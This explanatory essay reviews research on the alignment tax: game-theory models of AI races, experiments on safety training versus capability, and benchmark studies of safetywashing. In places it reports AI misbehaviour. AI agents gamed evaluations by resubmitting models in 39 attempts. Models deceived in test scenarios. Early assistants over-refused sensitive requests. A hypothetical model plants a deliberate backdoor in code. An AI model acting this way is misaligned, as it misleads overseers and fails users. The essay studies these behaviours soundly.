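The effect of safety research depends largely on whether dangerous failures give warning. A company can't sell a household robot that sometimes injures children. If researchers fix that fault, the company can sell the robot and use the money to build a more powerful one, which may fail in a way the fix doesn't cover. In this case the research has removed a warning but left the danger in place. If failures instead get worse gradually as systems improve, safety research reduces the harm at every stage and developers still see the remaining problems.

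*AI Safety* (2024) takes the argument further by comparing AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls and is hurt much more badly. Likewise, a safety measure that only delays the first failure until AI is more powerful makes the outcome worse. The argument is valid, but it assumes that failure is certain, and chalk is well worth having if it might get the climber to the top.

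Both arguments also assume that nobody else will deploy the system. A less cautious rival with a threshold of 20% would have deployed it at a 15% risk, so research that both developers adopt lowers the public's risk from 15% to 8%. The deployment-threshold argument is therefore most worrying when a few cautious developers lead the field, and much less worrying when somebody will deploy the technology anyway.

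### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Developers' costs also depend on the price of chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company's performance p and safety s are

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

X_p is the computing power a developer spends on performance, and X_s is the amount it spends on safety. A and B measure how productive this spending is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve as spending increases. θ is the size of the alignment tax. When it is high, a gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve, and when it is zero or negative, the two don't conflict.

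The number s gives the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of a safe outcome. If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of

$$c^{\,\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

If α and β are both 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, and θ is 2, quadrupling the company's computing power lowers s from 9 to 4.5 and the chance of a safe outcome from 90% to 82%. If θ is 0.5 instead, s rises to 12.7 and the chance of a safe outcome to 93%.

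This explains the paper's main result, which is that when the companies are identical, cheaper computing power makes them less safe if θ is greater than α/β and safer if θ is smaller. In the example, the threshold is θ = 1. Research that lowers the alignment tax from above this threshold to below it would therefore make falling chip prices good for safety instead of bad. None of the arguments about risk compensation includes this benefit.

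Jensen and colleagues also ask whether a government or cloud provider could improve safety by offering one company a discount. A large enough discount brings the chance of a safe outcome close to 100%, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the company wants only to win and doesn't profit from having a more powerful system.

A smaller discount on computing power can do harm, because the company that gets it may increase its performance faster than its safety, and its rivals may cut corners to keep up. Even if that company is somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals, the discount often makes a disaster more likely. Helping a much more worried company is usually better, at least if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

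The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues tested each claim by calculating the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values. The patterns they found might not hold for combinations they didn't test.

### When safety progress makes restraint easier

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development to let safety catch up, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking companies would slow down voluntarily. Their model has two companies, each of which can set its speed of development anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety improves at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no risk as long as neither company's capability is ahead of safety. If either company goes ahead, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

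The companies can race, which means developing at full speed forever. They can also pace, which means moving forward together at speed g so that capability never overtakes safety. Four other quantities decide which is more profitable:

- α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability (it has a different meaning from the α in the model of computing prices);
- β is the rate at which a company's profit falls as its rival's capability grows, and is smaller than α;
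- λ is the hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time while capability is ahead of safety;
- r is the discount rate, which measures how much less the companies value later profits.

In the simplest case λ is constant, however far ahead of safety the companies are. If they start level with each other and with safety, the total value of each company's future profits is

$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)} \qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r - (\alpha - \beta) + \lambda}$$

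Comparing the two shows that pacing together pays at least as well as racing together when

$$\lambda \ge (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

The left side is the danger the companies avoid by slowing down, and the right side is the growth in profit they give up. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the right side is 0.5. A hazard of 0.7 is above this, so pacing is worth more to each company (0.40) than racing (0.37). At a hazard of 0.3, racing would be worth 0.43 and both companies would prefer it.

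The companies may race even when both would be better off pacing. A company that slows down alone gives up more than one that slows down with its rival, because it also falls behind. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the companies could race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

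Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3 and racing stops being an equilibrium above 0.6. Two companies facing a hazard of 0.7 would then have no reason to keep racing. A company now gives up less by slowing down, because it can keep pace with safety while developing at 70% of full speed instead of 50%.

However, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress doesn't always end racing. In another version of the model, the hazard is small at first and grows in proportion to capability's lead over safety. Faster safety progress then makes racing safer too, because that lead grows more slowly when companies race. If the hazard grows gently enough with the lead, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as capability can. With the values above, this happens whenever the hazard grows by less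 than 4 for each unit of lead.

The gain from racing can be very small. In one example, a company with a slight lead earns 0.3448 if it races against a rival that always races, and 0.3396 if it first slows down until the rival catches up. The difference is less than 2%, but it is enough to keep the race going.

Companies are also more likely to race if they can hide their progress. When a company sees its rival's progress only after the rival deploys a model, the rival can secretly build a lead. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models can reduce this temptation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the same problem. In its model, a company facing a high risk wants to stop only if its rival stops too, and each may wait for the other to stop first.

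### Why the models disagree

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model use safety progress to increase capability, as they do in the safety-performance tradeoff model. When they pace, they advance exactly as fast as safety allows, and the risk stays at zero because both companies can see a definite threshold below which a disaster can't happen. In the tradeoff model, every gain in performance adds some risk, so there is no obvious place to stop.

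Real AI systems probably have no such line, and if they did, companies would disagree about where it was. Rules can create something similar. A company that must pass a safety test before it deploys a model has a fixed standard to meet. Cheaper safety helps it meet that standard sooner but doesn't let it accept more risk.

The models also differ in how much the companies can react to each other. In the model of computing prices, each company chooses only once, so it can't reward a rival for holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies watch each other and can change speed at any moment, so each has a reason to slow down if the other is likely to follow.

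A third difference is that safety is exogenous in Fudenberg and Koh's model, meaning that it improves at a rate the companies can't affect and costs them nothing. The maximum speed of development is always 1, so the model leaves out the possibility that safety improvements speed up capabilities, which is what makes research on the alignment tax controversial.

A small change to the model puts it back. Let the maximum speed be m instead of 1. With a constant hazard, pacing pays at least as well as racing when

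$$\lambda \ge (m - g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

The hazard needed for pacing now depends on the difference between the speed of capability (m) and the speed of safety (g). Suppose that research raises g from 0.5 to 0.7. If m stays at 1, the hazard needed falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the research also raises m to 1.2, the hazard needed is still 0.5, so the research does not encourage restraint. If m rises to 1.3, restraint becomes harder. A capabilities externality can therefore cancel or reverse the benefit that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

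*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that no one has measured g, which is how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, safety knowledge builds up as laboratories do more research. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The paper again sets the chance of catastrophe during that period at 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If every laboratory raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance falls to 53.6%. If they instead all move at the shared pace that is best for them as a group, development takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

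In this model, more safety research clearly improves outcomes, but slowing down improves them far more. This is partly due to an assumption that safety spending has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. A method that made the same spending much more productive could do better than these figures suggest.

Most of the models also assume that every company has access to the same safety methods and adopts them whenever it benefits from doing so. Technical AI safety research is less useful if reckless companies ignore it. *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an EA Forum post, argues that they may reject even convincing research because other work brings better returns, while cautious companies turn down profitable contracts on safety grounds and so have less to invest. If so, safety methods with a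 high alignment tax could shift the lead to the companies that care least about safety. This is an argument for lowering the tax, since cautious companies would then lose less ground. A model of a single reasonable developer, such as the one in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, can't capture this effect.

### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing against one other person.

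In every round, both players chose either Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 points compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival, 2 compared with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two shared them if they tied.

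A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk depended on how often the player had chosen Unsafe. A player who chose it in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that.

The researchers had announced in advance that they expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People's willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than either of the other groups, though the difference was fairly small.

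This looks like partial risk compensation. Players in the 10% group faced at most a 10% chance of a setback. Players in the 60% group would have had to choose Unsafe in no more than a sixth of their rounds to be that safe, and people chose it frequently in every group. Making Unsafe development less dangerous therefore led players to choose it more often but still left them safer.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds of the player doing the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical method. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which a company's restraint depends on what it expects its rival to do.

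The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simpler analyses, players who were ahead were no less likely to choose Unsafe. The effect appears only when the analysis includes the interaction between each player's last move and their position. In that analysis, after both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when players' first-round choices were left out. The researchers also looked for the effect only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

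Fernández Domingos and Han built a model to explain the behaviour, in which players can make the same choice every round or copy their rival's last move. When the maximum risk is 10%, the most successful strategy is always to play Unsafe. At 60% it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% to start with Safe and then copy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading language models in the same game and found that they played more extreme strategies than people do.

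Unlike in a real AI race, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the game-theory models, much of the danger comes from companies that put others at risk. The experiment also didn't directly test whether people choose safety more often when the alignment tax is lower. Such a test would have to vary the speed advantage of unsafe development, which was always half a step.

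## Experiments on whether alignment training is what makes models more helpful

The alignment tax is a given number in the game-theory models, but researchers can estimate it by testing the same model with and without alignment training. AE Studio makes a rough comparison of this kind in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, noting that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than its base model. One commenter replied that usefulness and alignment are nearly the same measurement here, because a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned.

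To tell the two apart, researchers need at least three versions of a model: the raw pretrained one, one trained only to be helpful, and one trained to be both helpful and harmless. Let R, H and B be their scores on some test of usefulness. The tax measured against the raw model is then

$$R - B = (R - H) + (H - B)$$

R − H is the tax of learning to follow instructions, which is usually negative, and H − B is the tax of learning to decline harm. Suppose a model scores 50 before either kind of training (R), 70 after helpfulness training (H) and 67 after harmlessness training as well (B). Helpfulness training added 20 points and harmlessness training took away 3, so the total tax is −17, which looks like a large bonus despite the loss from harmlessness training.

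### The first experiments

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, started with a method that involves no training. Two of the researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote 14 imaginary conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text, about 4,600 words long, before each question so that the model would continue in the same manner. The model stayed the same, so any change in its answers came from the prompt and the conversational format that went with it.

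On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size. Changing the layout of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did.

The prompt also raised the models' scores on about 200 questions that the researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But the researchers had not tried to separate alignment from capability in these questions, and larger models did somewhat better on them even without the prompt. The results on toxic language are more convincing. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the opening text was itself toxic, the reduction was greatest in the larger models. Greater capability can't explain this improvement,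 because without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones.

The experiment found a safety gain with a tax close to zero, but the alignment method was very mild. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might carry a larger tax.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used their work to train GPT-3 with RLHF. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of following instructions. Some of the original gap therefore came from GPT-3 not recognising what the user wanted, which a good prompt could partly fix.

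The training also took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was better value than building a larger model. This is a strong result about usefulness, but the evidence on safety is mixed.

The contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of tasks where it should have relied only on the text it was given, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the researchers asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

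One would expect this pattern from a model that has become better at following instructions, since it would be safer when users want safe answers and more dangerous when they don't. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that their models' greatest limitation was that they usually did what the user asked, even if it could cause harm.

People can also prefer a tuned model even when tuning has made it less truthful. They preferred the small InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, but it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The larger InstructGPT models did better than untuned GPT-3 models of the same size.

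### Helpfulness without harmlessness

In its next experiment, Anthropic collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For the helpfulness ratings, paid workers asked the model for help and picked the better of two answers. For the harmlessness ratings, the workers tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the worse answer. The researchers then trained some models on the helpfulness ratings alone and others on both sets.

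The models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were much less harmful and still very helpful. Since the two groups went through the same kind of training, the harmlessness ratings probably caused the difference.

Helpfulness training may even make a model's responses to harmful requests more harmful. Bai and colleagues tested this on their preference models, which have the same function as the reward model in RLHF. A preference model trained only on helpfulness ratings did much worse than chance at choosing the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness ratings did much worse than chance at choosing the more helpful answer.

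Training models to decline harmful requests also made many of them overcautious at an earlier stage of the project. They gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to how they had collected the ratings. Refusing is easy to learn, and because workers had picked only the worse answers, the models were never trained on what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

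The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was milder in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, a preference model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy in judging helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost 1.5%. These figures are for the preference model, so the effect on the assistant's own helpfulness could be different.

AE Studio quotes this paper as evidence for a negative alignment tax. On a set of standard tests, the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models generally did better after training for both targets, except on a trivia test. Smaller models did worse. But this compares the raw model with the finished one, so it gives R − B, not H − B.

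The gains in capability were also modest. On a Python test, RLHF improved the largest model, but giving the untuned version a couple of code examples in its prompt worked slightly better. The gains seem to have come at least partly from making existing ability easier to use, and they don't show that the harmlessness ratings helped.

One result suggests that training for harmlessness did little to reduce helpfulness. Workers preferred answers from the model trained to be both helpful and harmless over professional writers' answers 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the model trained only to be helpful. This is weak evidence, because Bai and colleagues found the result somewhat inconsistent with their other rankings and thought the writers' prompts were probably unlike ordinary conversations.

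Another experiment tested a way to decline harmful requests without changing the assistant. A separate detector measures how far the model's internal representation of a request is from those of ordinary requests for help. After seeing only ten harmful examples, the best detector rated a harmful request as more unusual than a harmless one about 94% of the time. A developer can add such a detector without reducing the model's abilities, except when it wrongly flags harmless requests, but can remove it just as easily.

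*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, starts from the more demanding baseline. Its researchers first used RLHF to train purely helpful assistants, then used AI feedback to train them to be harmless. Any helpfulness lost in the second step is the tax that a commercial developer would face.

### Process supervision

An alignment method is a better candidate for a negative tax if it beats the method a company would otherwise use. In 2023, OpenAI researchers argued that process supervision does this. Process supervision is an existing method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning, while the usual alternative, outcome supervision, rewards only the final result. If a model makes two mistakes in a calculation that cancel out, outcome supervision rewards the solution because the answer is right, but process supervision penalises the first mistake.

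In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on only the final answer, using mathematics problems. They used one fixed model to write many solutions to each problem and trained reward models to pick the best. People labelled about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied those chances to score the whole solution. A solution with five steps, each with a 98% chance of being correct, scores about 0.90, but the score drops to about 0.28 if one of those steps has only a 30% chance.

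With the step-by-step reward model, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. It also answered more questions from recent science and mathematics exams correctly than it did with outcome supervision (72.9% compared with 63.8%).

The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a more controlled test with smaller models, training them on identical solutions and changing only the kind of label. To avoid paying for more human work, they used their large reward model to label the solutions. Process supervision performed better at every amount of data. Part of its advantage over checking final answers came from not rewarding solutions that were right by luck, but it still performed better when the outcome labels also took account of faulty reasoning.

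Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. Their baseline, outcome supervision, is a strong one because a company with no interest in safety might well use it. But the comparison covers only performance. In mathematics, a computer can check final answers for almost nothing, while process supervision needed people to label individual steps, so the development tax was positive. The researchers argued that this difference would shrink in fields without easily checked answers, where a person judging a solution has to look for the first mistake anyway.

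The safety half of the claim rests on argument. Lightman and colleagues reasoned that process supervision rewards reasoning people approve of and reduces the incentive to exploit flaws in how people judge results. They measured how many problems the system solved and deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment can't show whether training a model this way makes it more honest or easier to oversee. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues comes closer to testing the safety benefit, since it found that process supervision reduced the use of faulty reasoning to reach correct answers. Process and outcome supervision were about equally accurate in that study, so the safety benefit came without a clear gain in performance.

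Other researchers treat the method simply as a way to increase capability. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) includes it in a survey of such techniques and estimates that it improves on outcome supervision by about 8%.

AE Studio cites OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence that process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning, improves both capability and alignment. The model, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. AE Studio points to its fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A commenter replied that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it used process supervision for o1.

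Even if OpenAI did use it, comparing o1 with its predecessor wouldn't show that process supervision caused any difference between them, since the models could differ in many other ways. People also disagree about whether visible reasoning makes a model safer. A participant in the online discussion *o1 is a bad idea* thought the benefit depends on the written reasoning being faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. The participant thought reasoning could stay faithful after heavy reinforcement learning but did not expect this to happen automatically.

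### Safety training on reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1's benchmark performance in January 2025 with its R1 model. DeepSeek taught R1 to reason through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, so strong reasoning doesn't require people to approve each step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models in *Safety Tax* and found that strong reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model safe.

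Researchers trained copies of a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. They then gave each copy 1,000 new harmful questions and three tests of mathematics and science.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
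|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable, but also more than three times as likely to give a harmful answer. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Using the SafeChain dataset instead halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered the reasoning score by 7 points.

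Huang and colleagues described the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable for models trained in this order, but their results on other models were less consistent. When they trained a model called LIMO on SafeChain, its score on a science test fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on the same test, though its rate of harmful answers fell by less than 9 points. The researchers suggested that SafeChain did little damage to this model because the training text came from a larger DeepSeek model and so resembled what the smaller one would write.

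If that explanation is right, some of the tax came from training the models on unfamiliar text, not from safety itself. A useful control would be to train another copy on 1,000 ordinary questions with equally short chains of thought. If its reasoning also collapsed, the refusals would not be the cause. The SafeChain paper had reported improved reasoning on some tests.

Later work has tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the model learns to be safe. It also describes a study that found a better trade-off with shorter lines of thought, which suggests that brevity was not DirectRefusal's only problem. *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, relies less on imitation. It first teaches the model to think about safety, then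 picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses several rewards that can be checked automatically.

Older chatbots showed a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues tested remedies for the capability lost during RLHF, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that even the best of them, merging models, left a slight loss. These results support research that lowers the alignment tax, but they give little reason to expect refusal training to make a model more capable.

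### AE Studio's own candidate

AE Studio has also tested a method based on its idea of building other people's interests into an AI. The method, self-other overlap, draws on research into empathy. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) explains how it works. The researchers run the model on one text that refers to the model itself and on a matching text that refers to someone else. They record the model's internal activity in both cases, A_self and A_other, and adjust the model to reduce the difference between them:

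$$\text{loss} = D(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}})$$

This training neither tells the model to be honest nor shows it any refusals. To test the result, the researchers adapted a text scenario designed to reveal whether language models deceive. They trained each model five times with different random settings and gave each trained version 250 examples. Training all three models took about 65 minutes.

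The workshop abstract reports that deceptive answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, fell from 95.2% to 15.9% with no observed loss on general tasks. AE Studio's *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, a summary on the company's website, reports that they fell from 73.6% to 17.2% for Mistral-7B and from 100% to 9.3% for another model. In a simple simulated world where agents collect items and tell each other where the items are, the trained agents were also consistently honest, while the untrained ones often lied to keep items for themselves.

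This is better evidence of a safety gain than a higher helpfulness score would be, because the researchers measured deception directly and compared each model with itself. Capability stayed about the same, so this isn't an example of a negative tax. The method meets the strict rule of Hendrycks and Mazeika but doesn't give companies the commercial incentive that AE Studio hoped for.

Mistral's two starting figures differ greatly, which suggests that the rate of deception depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. A model that represents itself and others more similarly might also become worse at tasks that require keeping track of who knows what, such as teaching or negotiation, and a general test could easily fail to detect this.

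### Automated alignment researchers

A much larger experiment from August 2026 measured both safety and capability for every method tested. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), giving in to jailbreaks and revealing private information. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and built on each other's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

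Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model starts at b on a safety test with a maximum of 1 and ends at s, the method has closed this fraction of the gap:

$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each test. A method that did well on two tests but brought no improvement on a third would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing only one version of a fault.

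The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on safety tests the agents had never seen. The unseen tests matter because each method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so its score on the original tests was probably partly luck. Most of the improvements also appeared in longer conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

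Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This excludes methods that make a model safe by making it useless, but it doesn't prove the tax was zero. A method failed only if the whole margin of error around its new score was below the margin around the old one. On a 500-question test, a model that scores 60% has a margin of about 4 points either way, so it could lose 8 points and still pass. The researchers say only that the methods largely preserved capability, and that other abilities may have suffered.

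For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety suggested methods for seven of the faults. For three of these faults, none of their ideas both improved safety and passed the capability check. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, but the people were at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results.

The experiment shows how research can lower the development tax as well as the performance tax. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding ways to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The researchers rejected methods that made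 the model refuse harmless requests more often or become more aware that it was being tested.

It is less clear whether such automation favours safety. Agents that can raise safety scores can probably raise capability scores too, and Chen and colleagues think capability may improve faster because feedback on it is easier to get. They also found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

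The experiment covers only faults that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research by AI agents could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next system was safe.

### How to isolate a safety gain

A controlled experiment would start with a model that already follows instructions well. Researchers would give two copies the same amount of further training, one on safety examples and the other on ordinary examples of similar length and style. They would then test both on unfamiliar safety problems, general ability and harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. Any difference in safety would come from the safety examples, and any difference in ability would be the alignment tax.

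Bai and colleagues came close to this in their training, because they changed the ratings the models learned from but kept the training method the same. Chen and colleagues came closer in their testing. Both experiments found safety gains on the faults they measured, but neither showed that those gains made a model more capable than helpfulness training alone would have.

Even a large gain in helpfulness scores can't replace the safety tests. The commenter who questioned the GPT-4 comparison described what a positive tax might look like. An untuned model sometimes writes professional code with a subtle but clearly deliberate backdoor, while the tuned model reliably writes beginner's code without one. Raters who missed the backdoor would prefer the professional code, and training on their ratings would reward the model that wrote the backdoor.

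## Benchmark studies of whether safety scores track general capability

Controlled experiments like these each cover only a few models. Benchmark scores are available for dozens of models, so researchers can use them to study whether models become safer simply by becoming more capable. If they do, a company can train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as the result of safety work. Research that fixes a fault also makes little difference if more capable models would have lost the fault anyway.

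### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared a wide range of safety benchmarks with general capability. The group includes Hendrycks and Mazeika, whose rule against raising general capability works only if researchers can tell capability and safety apart. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 open chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. The scores form a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test.
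2. They rescaled each column to have the same average and the same spread, so that no test counted for more just because its scores varied more.
3. They combined each model's 12 scores into one capabilities score, using the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible. Statisticians call this set of weights the first principal component.
4. They scored each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the models' order on that benchmark matched their order on the capabilities score.

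If w_j is the weight of test j, the capabilities score of model i is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij} w_j$$

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 test scores. It ranged from 4.85 for the strongest model, Mixtral 8x22B, to −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If d_i is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models with no ties, the correlation is

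$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, which Ren and colleagues write as 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and opposite rankings would give −100%.

### High correlations for preference and oversight benchmarks

The results varied widely between benchmarks:

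| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

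For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues therefore considered a safety benchmark with a similar figure to be barely distinct from a capability test, and counted anything below 40% as low.

The 40% threshold is a convention, and 26 models are too few to apply it precisely. Even if the models were independent, which they aren't because eight belong to the same Qwen series, the margin of error around a correlation of 40% would run from about zero to about 70%. The data are enough to distinguish ETHICS from sycophancy with confidence, but not a benchmark at 33% from one at 46%.

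Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. These included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which developers use to measure alignment with human preferences. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. MT-Bench scores also had a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks mostly measure capability, so a laboratory can raise its alignment scores without making its models any safer.

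Ren and colleagues reached the same conclusion about scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Researchers in this field often use GPQA and a reading test called QuALITY, and QuALITY scores had an 88.8% correlation with general capability. Ren and colleagues argued that many oversight methods are therefore repackaged ways to get better answers. They noted that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean process supervision and work that improves mathematics scores.

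A benchmark's label was a poor guide to how its scores correlated with general capability. Among tests of resistance to hostile inputs, an older set of deliberately tricky language questions had a correlation of 81.5%, while three sets of jailbreaks ranged from −28% to −43%. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was −37.3% for ambiguous questions and 76.8% for questions whose answer is given in the text. BBQ includes the second group only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

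### From many models to one method

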